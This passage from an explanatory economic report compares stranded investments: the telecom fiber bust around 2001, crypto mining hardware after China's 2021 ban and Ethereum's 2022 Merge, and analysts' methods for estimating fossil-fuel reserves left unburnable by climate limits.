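Revenue is a better measure of the financial trouble that resulted from too many companies selling service over the same trenches. Hogendorn compared the whole telecom industry's revenue with the length of the national networks and found that revenue per route mile fell by 65 percent after inflation between 1990 and 2001. The fall was 34 percent if each leased or swapped mile is counted only once, for the company that owned it.

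### Borrowing from the people who sold the equipment

New carriers had little revenue, so many sold high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. During the shakeout, Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the whole telecom industry's debt at $650 billion.

Swaps could make a weak carrier look healthier. If two carriers each sold the other $100 million of capacity, each could report $100 million of sales and treat its purchase as a long-term investment, although neither had gained cash or an outside customer. Odlyzko (2008) argued in *Technology manias* that insiders could see the lack of demand by 2001 and that creative accounting delayed the financial collapse until 2002.

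Equipment makers were the more unusual lenders. Under vendor financing, a supplier lends a customer the money to buy the supplier's own products. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* described these companies as some of the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom. The two largest North American suppliers, Lucent and Nortel, both lent heavily:

- Lucent extended $8.1 billion of credit in all, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*.
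- Nortel's credit commitments stood at $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 and $2.8 billion three months later, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

Customers had not drawn all of this money, so suppliers could lose less than they had committed. But the loans were badly secured. If a customer failed, the supplier could repossess its equipment, but it would be selling when the whole industry had stopped buying, like the owners of cancelled reactors.

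Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. If NETtel had drawn all of the credit, Nortel could have recovered at most 14 cents on the dollar, even if no other creditor took a share.

When a customer failed to pay for equipment bought on credit, the supplier lost less cash than it wrote off. Lucent's gross margin on equipment for fixed networks was about 39 percent in its 2000 financial year, so equipment that it sold for $100 million cost about $61 million to make. If a customer bought that equipment entirely on credit and Lucent recovered $14 million, Lucent would write off $86 million but lose only $47 million in cash. The other $39 million of the write-off was profit that Lucent had reported but never received.

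A lender that cut off a struggling borrower could be sued. Winstar, a carrier unrelated to the savings-bank case of the same name, owed Lucent $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001. Treasury & Risk (2001) reported that Winstar had sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent caused the bankruptcy by not providing $1 billion of financing it had promised in 1998.

### Who lost?

**Shareholders** lost almost everything in the companies that failed. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting to a large accounting fraud. Its main shares had traded above $60 in 1999. By June 2003 they were worth 4 cents, and outside investors' holdings in the company totaled about $130 million, according to the renamed company (MCI, 2004). Shareholders in companies that avoided bankruptcy also did badly. Level 3, one of the largest new networks, had lost more than 95 percent of its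 market value by September 2002.

WorldCom's defrauded investors recovered a little through a penalty the company paid: $500 million in cash and 10 million new shares, to be distributed to victims of the fraud (SEC, 2004). The company already belonged to its creditors under bankruptcy law, so in effect they paid the penalty.

**Bondholders** did better, but their recoveries varied widely. Most WorldCom bondholders received 35.7 cents on the dollar in new shares and bonds, according to *MCI emerges from Chapter 11*. *Judge OKs MCI's Chapter 11 plan* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2003) reported that the plan erased $35 billion of debt. Creditors lost less than that because they received shares in exchange for part of the debt.

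Global Crossing's creditors recovered much less. The company went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. A rescue deal that August gave its creditors roughly $300 million in cash, $200 million in new notes and 38.5 percent of the reorganized company. New investors were paying $250 million for the other 61.5 percent, which made the creditors' shares worth about $157 million. In total, creditors got about $657 million, or 5 cents per dollar owed. Bondholders probably got less, because banks with collateral ranked ahead of them. WorldCom's creditors did better partly because they took over a telephone business with millions of paying customers, while Global Crossing had mostly a network in a market that already had too many.

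**Suppliers** lost money on loans to their customers and then lost the customers. At the end of 2002, Nortel Networks had $1.12 billion in outstanding customer loans and did not expect to collect $824 million (74 percent) of it. Lucent's fixed-network business set aside about $2.1 billion for bad debts over two financial years.

The collapse in orders hurt the suppliers more. Lucent's fixed-network sales fell from $18.7 billion in 2000 to $6.4 billion in 2002, and the whole company lost about $28 billion over its 2001 and 2002 financial years, much of it from writing down assets. Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001, according to The Register's *Nortel in black pit of despair* (2002). Some of the lost sales had depended on the suppliers lending customers the money to buy.

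**Workers** lost jobs on a similar scale. Nortel was cutting its staff from 95,000 to 45,000. Congress had funded severance for the collider workers in Texas, but no public body had set aside money to wind down the fiber projects.

**Taxpayers** bore a small part of the loss through the tax code. Lucent received about $1 billion in income tax refunds in its 2002 financial year, including $616 million that followed a change in tax law. But it also took a $4.8 billion tax charge, mainly because it was no longer confident of earning enough profit to use its remaining deductions. A utility with captive customers, by contrast, could usually count on future profits to deduct a loss from.

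### Why couldn't the carriers charge their customers?

Long Island's utility collected the cost of Shoreham from people who had no other source of electricity. But if a long-distance carrier raised prices to pay for idle fiber, its customers could move to a rival that also had idle fiber, and no commission guaranteed the carrier a return on its investment. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, observed in 2002 that competition had pushed prices to previously unheard-of lows for every type of carrier except the established local telephone companies, which still faced little competition.

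Long contracts gave carriers little protection either. Companies often sold undersea capacity under 25-year contracts, but a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years. Odlyzko argued that such a contract was useful for only about three years. Customers who had paid in advance were also at risk, because bankruptcy courts frequently cancelled long-term fiber leases.

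Bankruptcy then pushed prices down further. The carrier 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million, as Odlyzko, in *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, records. The cable cost $10 million a year to run. If investors want a 10 percent return, and ignoring wear and tear, the two owners needed very different revenues:

| | Original owner | Buyer after the crash |
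|---|---|---|
| Paid for the cable | $850 million | $18 million |
| 10 percent return on that price | $85 million a year | $1.8 million a year |
| Running cost | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Revenue needed | $95 million a year | $11.8 million a year |

The buyer could charge 88 percent less than the original owner and still make an acceptable profit. Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 percent in each of the previous two years, which is also a total fall of 88 percent. The match is partly luck, since one cable did not set the market price, but it shows how a carrier that had shed its debts could ruin one that was still paying them.

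Hogendorn compared this with American railroads in the late 19th century. A bankrupt railroad's track had no other use, so the line kept running under new owners and the number of competitors didn't fall. Hogendorn expected the fiber market to recover more easily because many carriers owned few of their routes and could leave the market for good. EPIK, for example, cut its network from 11,500 route miles to 1,244 within a year and went back to serving Florida.

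### What happened to the dark fiber?

Companies with cash bought networks cheaply. A group led by the investor Warren Buffett put $500 million into Level 3, which planned to use the money to buy weaker rivals. These sales did not create more traffic to fill the networks. The 360networks cable alone had equipment to carry 192 gigabits per second, while average Internet traffic across the whole Atlantic was about 70 gigabits per second.

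It is unclear how long the unused "dark" fiber took to fill. If 2.7 percent of capacity was in use in 2002 and traffic doubled every year, the rest would have filled in a little over five years. At 40 percent annual growth, which one WorldCom executive expected for 2003, it would have taken almost 11. Both estimates assume that the capacity of each strand stayed the same. But carriers could raise capacity by installing better lasers on strands they were already using, so they needed the dark ones later, if at all.

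ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* states that networks eventually used all the dark fiber from the boom. Odlyzko's impression in 2023, from talking to people in the industry, was that much of it was never used because better fiber came on the market. He said he lacked solid data and asked network engineers for figures from even one large carrier. Neither source gives a measurement, but Odlyzko's account is more convincing because it explains why a carrier that needed more capacity might still leave old fiber unused.

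The conduits may have been more valuable than the unused fiber. Carriers often buried four and put cable in only one. Odlyzko had heard that some later pulled newer fiber through the empty ones, which saved them from digging again, the most expensive part of the job.

### Did the public gain from the bust?

The fiber laid in the dot-com era gave later Internet users cheap bandwidth, and Third Bit's *A Short History of Fads* (2026) cites it as an example of the common view that bubbles hurt investors but can leave useful infrastructure behind. Much of the users' gain, however, was money that investors had lost. Users of the 360networks cable after its sale could pay up to $83 million a year less than its builders had needed, and the builders lost $832 million. Society as a whole gained only if low prices led people to do valuable things online that they would not otherwise have done, or if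 the cable saved someone from building another one later.

Building too early also costs money. Suppose a carrier spends $100 on a conduit that nobody needs for eight years. At a 10 percent discount rate, avoiding a $100 expense eight years from now is worth $47 today. So even if a later carrier reused the whole conduit, building it early would have wasted about half the money, unless digging had become much more expensive in the meantime.

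In 2008, Odlyzko estimated that about $100 billion had gone into long-haul fiber and called the spending a waste, apart from some indirect benefit in forcing the industry to restructure. He thought the dot-com companies had been a much better deal for society, since Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failed ones had cost. He also judged Britain's railway mania of the 1840s less wasteful. Its investors lost about a third of their money, but railway traffic grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900.

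Hogendorn reached a milder conclusion, that carriers had leased and swapped too many routes but had not dug too many. By his measure, the physical routes were split among the equivalent of about eight equal-sized companies in 2001, a number he considered high for such an industry but closer to sustainable. The two views are partly compatible, because Hogendorn counted miles of trench, and a reasonable number of trenches can still hold far too much fiber. His test also measured how crowded the market was, not whether each route was worth its cost. Odlyzko's $100 billion is a round number from a lecture, and it doesn't subtract the value of conduits that carriers reused.

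The electronics lost value faster than anything underground. After the crash, carriers had few busier routes that could use their surplus lasers and switches, and few buyers for them, although this equipment, unlike a trench, was movable. "When the bubble burst, the value of the equipment plummeted," one banker said in GlobalCapital's *Vendors Escaping Bludgeoned Leap Paper*. Technical progress also made old equipment less attractive. Operators retired the first transatlantic fiber cable, opened in 1988, after 14 years because a single color of light on a newer cable could carry about 18 times as much data as the entire old one.

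Dark fiber avoided much of this loss because its owners had not yet bought the electronics for it. A buyer could leave the fiber in the ground at little cost and add up-to-date equipment when traffic grew, and no law prevented anyone from using it. Idle AI chips may not keep their value nearly as well, and a government that ordered a pause might also forbid their new owners to use them.

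## What happened to mining computers after China's ban and Ethereum's switch?

Owners of unused fiber could leave it in the ground until traffic grew, but owners of cryptocurrency mining computers had less time because faster machines soon make old ones unprofitable. In June 2021 China shut down Bitcoin mining, and many miners moved their machines to other countries. In September 2022 the Ethereum network changed its rules and stopped paying miners everywhere, so moving abroad did not help. The outcome for owners then depended on whether their hardware had another use.

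### What mining computers do

Bitcoin and Ethereum each keep a public record of payments, which computers extend one block at a time. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, compares mining to a guessing game. A computer tries numbers until one of them completes a block, and its owner receives new coins. More guesses per second improve the chance of winning, so miners keep adding hardware. The network adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks arriving at a steady rate, so extra machines mostly change who gets the coins rather than how many are issued.

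Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips designed for a single calculation and useless for almost anything else. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics processors (GPUs), which can also run video games and AI software.

### China's ban moved machines abroad

China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated these shares by locating miners with data from mining pools, whose members share their rewards. The government cracked down on mining in the spring of 2021 and imposed a blanket ban in September (Forkast, 2022).

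Global mining power fell by 38 percent in June. Rauchs (2021) noted in *Geographic shift* that this was roughly China's share, which suggests that miners there stopped at about the same time.

The shutdown made mining more profitable elsewhere, because 38 percent of the competition was gone and the number of coins to share was unchanged. Each remaining machine could earn about 1.6 times as many coins as before (1/0.62), which gave Chinese owners a strong reason to ship their machines abroad. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) attributes the gradual recovery that summer to containers of machines reaching their destinations.

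Computing power hit a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses a second, on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it had recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The table shows each country's estimated share.

| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
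|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Machines moved out of China account for only part of the recovery. The Cambridge figures imply that computing power outside China rose by about 58 EH/s between May 2021 and January 2022, while China's fell by about 31 EH/s. Unless covert miners in China had bought a lot of new equipment, nearly half of the growth elsewhere came from machines that had never mined in China.

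China's recovery is harder to interpret. Its reported computing power jumped from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that some had kept mining all summer while disguising their location, then become less cautious. But the global total had fallen by about as much as China's whole share in June, so most Chinese miners must have stopped at first. By January, China had about 40 EH/s, or 56 percent of its level the previous May. If that estimate is right, the ban permanently removed less than half of the country's mining.

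Miners could move only to places with available electricity and a tolerant government. Kazakhstan's mining power peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. After power shortages, its government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones, and by January 2022 mining power had fallen to 25 EH/s.

### Ethereum's halt applied everywhere

Ethereum's developers had always intended mining to be temporary. On September 15, 2022, after years of delays, they replaced it in a change called "the Merge". The new system selects who adds the next block largely by how much of Ethereum's currency each participant has put up as collateral, so fast computers no longer give anyone an advantage.

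Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) estimated that about 20 million GPUs had been mining Ethereum. A week before the switch, *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) valued the hardware at $8 billion. Miners had earned $2.4 billion in May 2021, their best month, and $1.29 billion in March 2022, according to The Block's *Ethereum miners reach $1.29 billion in revenues in March* (2022). Their revenue was about $22.1 million a day just before the switch, then fell to zero.

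They could still mine smaller coins, but Ethereum Classic, the largest alternative, paid its miners a total of only about $0.5 million a day. Harper and Vera calculated that the three best alternatives could absorb 16 percent of Ethereum's computing power before the average miner, paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, stopped making money.

That forecast proved largely accurate. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 41 percent of Ethereum's computing power moved to other coins at the peak, but only about 12 percent was still there five months later. Income per unit of computing had fallen by 87.7 percent. A high-end RTX 3090 card had been earning $2.80 a day before the Merge. On the day of the Merge, it could earn about $0.65 through one popular mining service, less than the $0.80 of electricity it used. Some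 owners kept mining anyway because they wanted the heat, hoped the coins would rise in value or believed in the project.

People kept buying cards despite the long warning. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 percent of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. In January 2022, a second-hand RTX 3090 cost $2,609 and earned less than $4 a day after electricity costs. Someone who bought one at the end of that month, mined until the Merge and sold the card in October for $812 would have lost about $890 even if it had earned a steady $4 a day. The repeated delays may have persuaded buyers that they had more time.

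### Did graphics cards keep their value?

The table shows average eBay prices for second-hand GPUs, from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) and *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*.

| Card | April 2021 | August 2022 | September 1–14, 2022 | October 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $3,025 | $957 | $897 | $812 | $871 |
| RTX 3080 | $2,199 | $665 | $609 | $562 | $594 |
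| RX 5700 XT (older) | – | $276 | $218 | $177 | $167 |

Most of the fall in graphics card prices came before the Merge. The price of the RTX 3080 fell by more than $1,500 between April 2021 and August 2022 and by about $100 over the next two months, then rose in November. Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, expected card prices to fall by another 25 percent by the end of the year, or 15 percent at best. Harper also knew of many miners who had sold their cards over the summer, so the announcement of the Merge probably brought some of the losses forward.

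It is hard to say how much of the earlier fall the Merge caused, because coin prices had also dropped, the pandemic chip shortage had eased and new cards were about to go on sale. The older RX 5700 XT fell further, by 39 percent between August and November.

In November an RTX 3080 still sold for 85 percent of its $699 list price, because gamers wanted it. Owners who had paid list price and mined for a year or two could have made a substantial profit, but for those who had paid $2,199 at the peak, the card had lost 73 percent of its purchase price.

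Owners of specialized machines had no such fallback. In 2022 the manufacturer Bitmain released the Antminer E9, an Ethereum ASIC that cost $9,999. HotHardware's *Crypto Has Crashed But Bitmain Unveils A Miner* reports that it could mine as fast as 25 RTX 3080 graphics cards for about the list price of 14. Just before the Merge, it would have earned about $61 a day. On Ethereum Classic, at the height of the rush into that coin, it would have earned about $3.90 a day, less than the $4.61 its electricity cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 14 graphics cards would still have sold for about $8,300 in November.

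Bitcoin machines also lost more value than GPUs. Their prices fell by as much as 85 percent in the year or so to December 2022, while the RTX 3090 lost 67 percent between January and November. This comparison is weaker because Bitcoin mining continued and the machines' prices fell mainly with the price of the coin. Specialization also did little harm in China's case, since Bitcoin machines worked just as well in Texas. It becomes costly when a machine's only use disappears everywhere. A general-purpose chip keeps its value only if enough people want it for something else. Millions of gamers could use a miner's graphics card, but few households could use a data-center AI chip. AI chips also lose value as newer models arrive.

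### Who bore the losses?

Most Ethereum miners were individuals or small operators, according to The Block. They bore the loss themselves because they had no captive customers to charge and no guarantee that the network would keep paying them.

Chip sellers lost sales even before the Merge. Worldwide sales of desktop graphics cards fell from $13.7 billion in the third quarter of 2021 to $5.5 billion in the second quarter of 2022, according to figures published by Wccftech. The number of cards sold fell by only 18 percent, but the average price halved. Sellers with unsold stock had to cut prices, and Nvidia's RTX 3090 Ti dropped from $1,999 to $1,099. Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'* reported that card sellers in China were also struggling with falling prices. Manufacturers soon recovered because of demand from AI companies.

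Lenders suffered most in Bitcoin mining, where a 75 percent fall in the coin's price and expensive electricity, rather than a halt, caused the losses. These losses still show what can happen when a borrower's only collateral is specialized computers. In June 2022, BNN Bloomberg reported an estimate that miners had borrowed up to $4 billion against their machines. In many of these loans, the lender could seize only the machines, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Once the machines were worth less than the debt, a borrower could gain by handing them over, even if it had the cash to pay.

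The table shows three borrowers that defaulted on or gave up loans from NYDIG, a large cryptocurrency lender.

| Borrower | Machines | Debt | What the lender could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronghold | About 26,000 | $67 million | Machines worth less than $50 million |
| Core Scientific | 27,403 | $38.6 million | Machines worth about $25 million |
| Iris Energy | About 35,000 | $107.8 million | A $20 million settlement, plus any value left in the machines |

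*For the company behind one of last year's buzziest crypto IPOs* (Tully, 2022) gives the terms on which Stronghold returned its mining machines. Returning them left the company at least $17 million better off. Core Scientific was already bankrupt when it handed over its machines, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm Sends 27,403 Mining Machines to Lender NYDIG*. Core Scientific had also owed $54 million on machines to BlockFi, a lender that went bankrupt too.

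According to Data Center Dynamics, Iris Energy had put its loans in separate subsidiaries, so its lender, NYDIG, had no claim on the rest of the company. NYDIG pursued Iris Energy in court in Canada and Australia and settled in 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Discloses $20M Settlement With NYDIG* (2025). If each machine was worth as much as Core Scientific's, NYDIG recovered about half of the debt before legal costs.

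Repossessed machines were hard to sell because so many others were already for sale. Some lenders used them to mine Bitcoin themselves. The lender NYDIG paid Greenidge, another borrower, to run machines that NYDIG had taken over.

### The sites were worth more than the machines

After its default, Iris Energy unplugged the mining machines it had pledged as collateral, freeing about 90 megawatts of power, but kept its data centers (The Block's *Bitcoin miner Iris Energy unplugs hardware collateralizing over $100 million in loans*). The company, now called IREN, has since moved into AI using new chips. IREN said it bought 4,200 Nvidia GPUs for about $193 million and installed them at an existing site in Canada, while using spare space elsewhere to maintain its Bitcoin mining. In 2026 a subsidiary borrowed $3.6 billion to buy more GPUs for a contract with Microsoft (TheEnergyMag's *IREN Secures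 $3.6B Financing for Microsoft GPU AI Buildout at ~5.9% Cost* (2026)).

Core Scientific's sites also recovered after its machines had lost most of their value. In July 2025 the AI cloud company CoreWeave agreed to buy the company for $9 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies wanted miners' large sites and power supplies, which were hard to find elsewhere. The deal fell through, but Core Scientific kept converting its sites. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $215.4 million from hosting other companies' computers and billed them for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Hosting made up 92 percent of its revenue, and the company planned to stop mining Bitcoin by the end of the year (Chowdhary, *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, 2026).

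Hut 8 and HIVE, two large mining companies, also turned their Ethereum GPUs to AI and other heavy computing after the Merge. Both reported major losses, though the fall in Bitcoin's price may explain much of them. HIVE's AI business has stayed fairly small. S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts in February that AI and similar computing would bring in 15 percent of HIVE's revenue that year, compared with 71 percent at both IREN and Core Scientific.

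De Vries cites reports that 250,000 to 500,000 new Bitcoin machines sat unused in 2022 for lack of rack space. Bitcoin miners took over some of the space and power that Ethereum miners had given up.

However, converting a mining site to AI is expensive and often impractical. Many mining companies put their machines in simple containers that lack the high-density cooling and backup systems AI customers need. BitcoinMiningStock put Core Scientific's conversion cost at $1.5 million to $3 million per megawatt. Core Scientific's hosting revenue in the third quarter ran at about $1.8 million a year per megawatt, so the conversion cost equals roughly one to two years of that revenue, before operating costs.

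Some sites had value even without computers. Stronghold burned waste coal at two power plants in Pennsylvania to run its mining computers. After giving up most of the computers, it planned to sell about two-thirds of its electricity to the grid. It expected revenue of $63 million over six months, only $9 million less than under its previous plan, with much lower operating costs. Most miners didn't own power plants, but several in Texas also found that selling the electricity they had reserved paid better than mining.

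## How do analysts estimate what climate policy would strand?

Losses from climate policy are harder to estimate than Ethereum miners' losses because most of them have not happened and some may never happen. The miners knew years in advance that mining would end, and they could look up the price of a used graphics card. Burning all the fossil fuel that companies and states count as reserves would warm the world well past the limits governments have agreed on. Analysts call the reserves that can't be burned within those limits "unburnable carbon". Since 2011 they have tried to work out where it is, what it is worth and who has invested in it.

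### The calculation

1. Choose a temperature limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it.
2. Work out the remaining carbon budget, which is how much more carbon dioxide people can emit without exceeding the limit.
3. Add up the carbon dioxide that burning all reserves would release. Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract profitably under current conditions.
4. Subtract the budget from that total, and estimate what the excess is worth to its owners.

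The second step is possible because warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, by about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over the decade to 2025, which left 0.26°C before a limit of 1.5°C. Scientists expect other pollutants to use up about 0.10°C of that. The other 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, counted from the middle of that decade, and emissions since then have used up most of it. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

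For higher limits, Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025) gives budgets of 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The table subtracts 2026 emissions of 43 billion tonnes from both. *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) estimated that burning all reserves would release about 2,900 billion tonnes.

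| Limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Unburnable (billion tonnes) | Unburnable share of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 2,750 | 95% |
| 1.7°C | 480 | 2,420 | 83% |
| 2°C | 1,010 | 1,890 | 65% |

The reserves estimate dates from around 2010, and companies have since burned some of those reserves and added others. Even if they had added none, roughly 2,300 billion tonnes would be left, and more than half of it would be unburnable under a 2°C limit. The table also overstates how much fuel owners could burn, because deforestation and other land-use changes use up part of the carbon budget.

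### Which reserves would stay in the ground?

Carbon Tracker, a group that studies how financial markets treat climate risk, brought this calculation to investors in its 2011 report *Unburnable Carbon*. The report started from a budget of 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2000 to 2050, which gave a one-in-five chance of exceeding 2°C of warming. The world emitted 321 billion tonnes in the first decade, leaving 565 billion. Burning all the world's fossil fuel reserves would emit 2,795 billion tonnes, so about 80 percent of them were unburnable. Companies listed on stock markets held reserves that would emit 745 billion tonnes. If every owner had to leave the same share in the ground, these companies could burn only enough to emit 149 billion.

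Carbon Tracker expected energy use to exhaust its budget by 2027, and fossil emissions have stayed close to the path it assumed. Yet the 2°C budget in the table is about 1,010 billion tonnes, partly because it accepts a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. The choice of acceptable risk can therefore change the budget by hundreds of billions of tonnes.

Equal shares for every owner are also unrealistic, because some fuels emit more carbon than others and some fields cost far more to run. McGlade and Ekins used a model of the world energy system that finds the cheapest way to meet demand within a 2°C limit. The table shows the share of reserves left unused in the model before 2050, assuming some plants can capture their carbon dioxide.

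| Region | Oil | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 38% | 61% | 99% |
| Former Soviet Union | 18% | 50% | 94% |
| United States | 6% | 4% | 92% |
| China and India | 25% | 63% | 66% |
| Canada | 74% | 24% | 75% |
| World | 33% | 49% | 82% |

In the model, Canada leaves most of its oil in the ground because much of it is bitumen, which is expensive to produce. The United States uses nearly all of its oil because its buyers are close by. Without carbon capture, the unused share of coal rises only from 82 to 88 percent, since capture is assumed to be costly and slow to build.

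McGlade and Ekins warned against simply subtracting the budget from reserves. Some deposits that companies do not yet count as reserves will turn out cheaper to produce than some existing reserves, and every barrel from a new deposit leaves less room in the budget for existing ones. Their map shows the least-cost way to stay within the budget and is not a forecast. Canada, for example, has not agreed to leave three-quarters of its oil in the ground while the United States uses almost all of its own.

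### From tonnes to dollars

A tonne of unburnable coal may be worth almost nothing to its owner, while a barrel of cheap oil can be very profitable. Analysts therefore add up lost profits:

Stranded value = Σ (profit expected before − profit expected now) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where t is the number of years from now and r is the discount rate. Suppose investors expected a field to earn $100 million a year for 15 years, starting now, and tighter policy leads them to expect $60 million. The lost $40 million a year is worth about $412 million at a 6 percent discount rate, or $335 million at 10 percent. The field loses that value even if it never closes.

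*Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets* (Mercure et al., 2018) compares the oil, gas and coal sales that investors seemed to expect with sales on a path that met the 2°C target. It puts the loss to owners at about $12 trillion by 2035, or $4 trillion after discounting at 10 percent. This assumes that low-cost producers, such as some Middle Eastern states, keep up their output as demand falls, which lowers prices and pushes higher-cost producers out of the market. *The end of energy as we know it*, by Cambridge Econometrics, a consultancy that worked on the study, puts the discounted loss at $2 trillion even without new policies, because cleaner technology was already cutting demand.

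Owners lose much more than society as a whole. World output changed by less than 1 percent in the model because fuel importers, such as China and most EU members, gained roughly what exporters, such as Russia, Canada and the United States, lost.

### Who finally bears the loss?

*Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and eight colleagues, 2022) traces losses from individual oil and gas fields to the people and governments that ultimately own them. In the paper's scenario, investors initially expect existing policies to continue, which would warm the planet by 3.5°C. In 2022 they come to believe that the European Union and East Asia will meet their net-zero pledges, which would limit warming to about 2°C. The lost profits over 15 years, discounted at 6 percent, total $1.4 trillion.

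The team combined a database of 43,439 fields with one of about 1.8 million companies connected by 3.2 million shareholdings. Their model passes each loss on to shareholders in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a field loses $100 million and an oil company owns 60 percent of it. The company loses $60 million, and an investment firm with a quarter of the company's shares loses $15 million. But if the company has only $50 million of equity, its shareholders lose $50 million and its creditors are exposed to the other $10 million.

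At each stage except the last, more of the loss shifts to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The last stage shifts a little back to foreign clients of fund managers in those countries.

| Where the loss is counted | OECD share |
|---|---|
| Country of the oil or gas field | 39.2% |
| Headquarters of the oil or gas company | 51.7% |
| Companies and funds that own its shares | 57.1% |
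| Final owners | 55.5% |

Britain's loss is nine times larger when losses are assigned by company headquarters than by the location of the fields. Governments ultimately bear $484 billion, or 34 percent of the total, mostly outside the OECD, where states own many oil companies. At 239 companies, losses exceed equity by a combined $129 billion, which could fall on creditors. The remaining $800 billion or so falls on individuals, directly or through funds, and on unidentified owners. Pension funds bear $90 billion of the losses through direct holdings.

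In the United States, the wealthiest tenth of households would bear about 82 percent of the country's loss, but that is only 0.4 percent of their net worth. Semieniuk and Holden warn that these investors could still lobby for a bailout. Full compensation would cost most rich countries no more than 1 to 2 percent of a year's GDP, which governments could afford. Investors who expect to be compensated have less reason to stop drilling.

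The totals are more reliable than the results for any single company. The team used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the balance sheets of about 1.3 million companies, and two different sets of estimates gave similar totals for the losses that reached creditors. The study leaves out the wages and suppliers' income that disappear with production. Lost revenue, which pays for both, is about four times the lost profit, so people who own no oil shares could lose a great deal.

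### Have investors already priced in the risk?

A company's share price depends mostly on what it will sell soon. Suppose a company has 40 years of reserves and expects the same profit every year. At a 10 percent discount rate, the first 15 years provide about 78 percent of its value. A ban on all production after that would strand more than 60 percent of its reserves but reduce its value by only about 22 percent. Carbon Tracker's claim that 80 percent of reserves are unburnable therefore doesn't imply that oil shares should lose 80 percent of their value.

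This objection is much weaker against the later estimates. Semieniuk and Holden ignored profits beyond 15 years and still found a loss of $1.4 trillion, because falling demand also lowers the price of the fuel companies sell in the near term. If a barrel costs $40 to produce and its price falls from $70 to $55, the company's profit halves even if it sells just as much oil.

Investors may also have priced in the risk already. Carbon Tracker argued that nobody in the capital markets recognized that governments might do what they said they would. CCCEP's *$674 billion annual spend on ‘unburnable’ fossil fuel assets* (2013), from a British research center, pointed to the money that companies spent in one year on finding and developing more fossil fuels. But that spending does not prove investors had ignored the risk. An investor who sees a 20 percent chance of a policy that would cut a company's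 value by 30 percent should mark its shares down by only 6 percent, and may still want the company to drill wells that pay back quickly.

Studies of share prices suggest that investors notice the risk of stranding. Paul Griffin and colleagues found that shares in the 63 largest American oil and gas companies fell 1.5 to 2 percent after scientists published research in 2009 showing that most reserves were unburnable. Suphi Sen and Marie-Theres von Schickfus studied a German proposal to cut coal power and found that investors took this risk into account but expected the government to compensate the owners. A stable share price can therefore mean that investors doubt a policy will happen, or that they expect taxpayers to cover the losses.

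### What if the policy never arrives?

Doubts about climate policy have grown since these estimates appeared. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, closed in October 2025 after the largest American banks left. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

Mercure replied that cheaper clean technology would strand assets anyway. Later evidence partly supports this. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add. That slows the growth in fossil fuel use but is not enough to cause a lasting decline.

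Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, mainly because the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil use. This fall is poor evidence of stranding, because a shortage raises the price of oil and producers who can still deliver it may earn more. A policy that reduces demand instead lowers the price for all producers.

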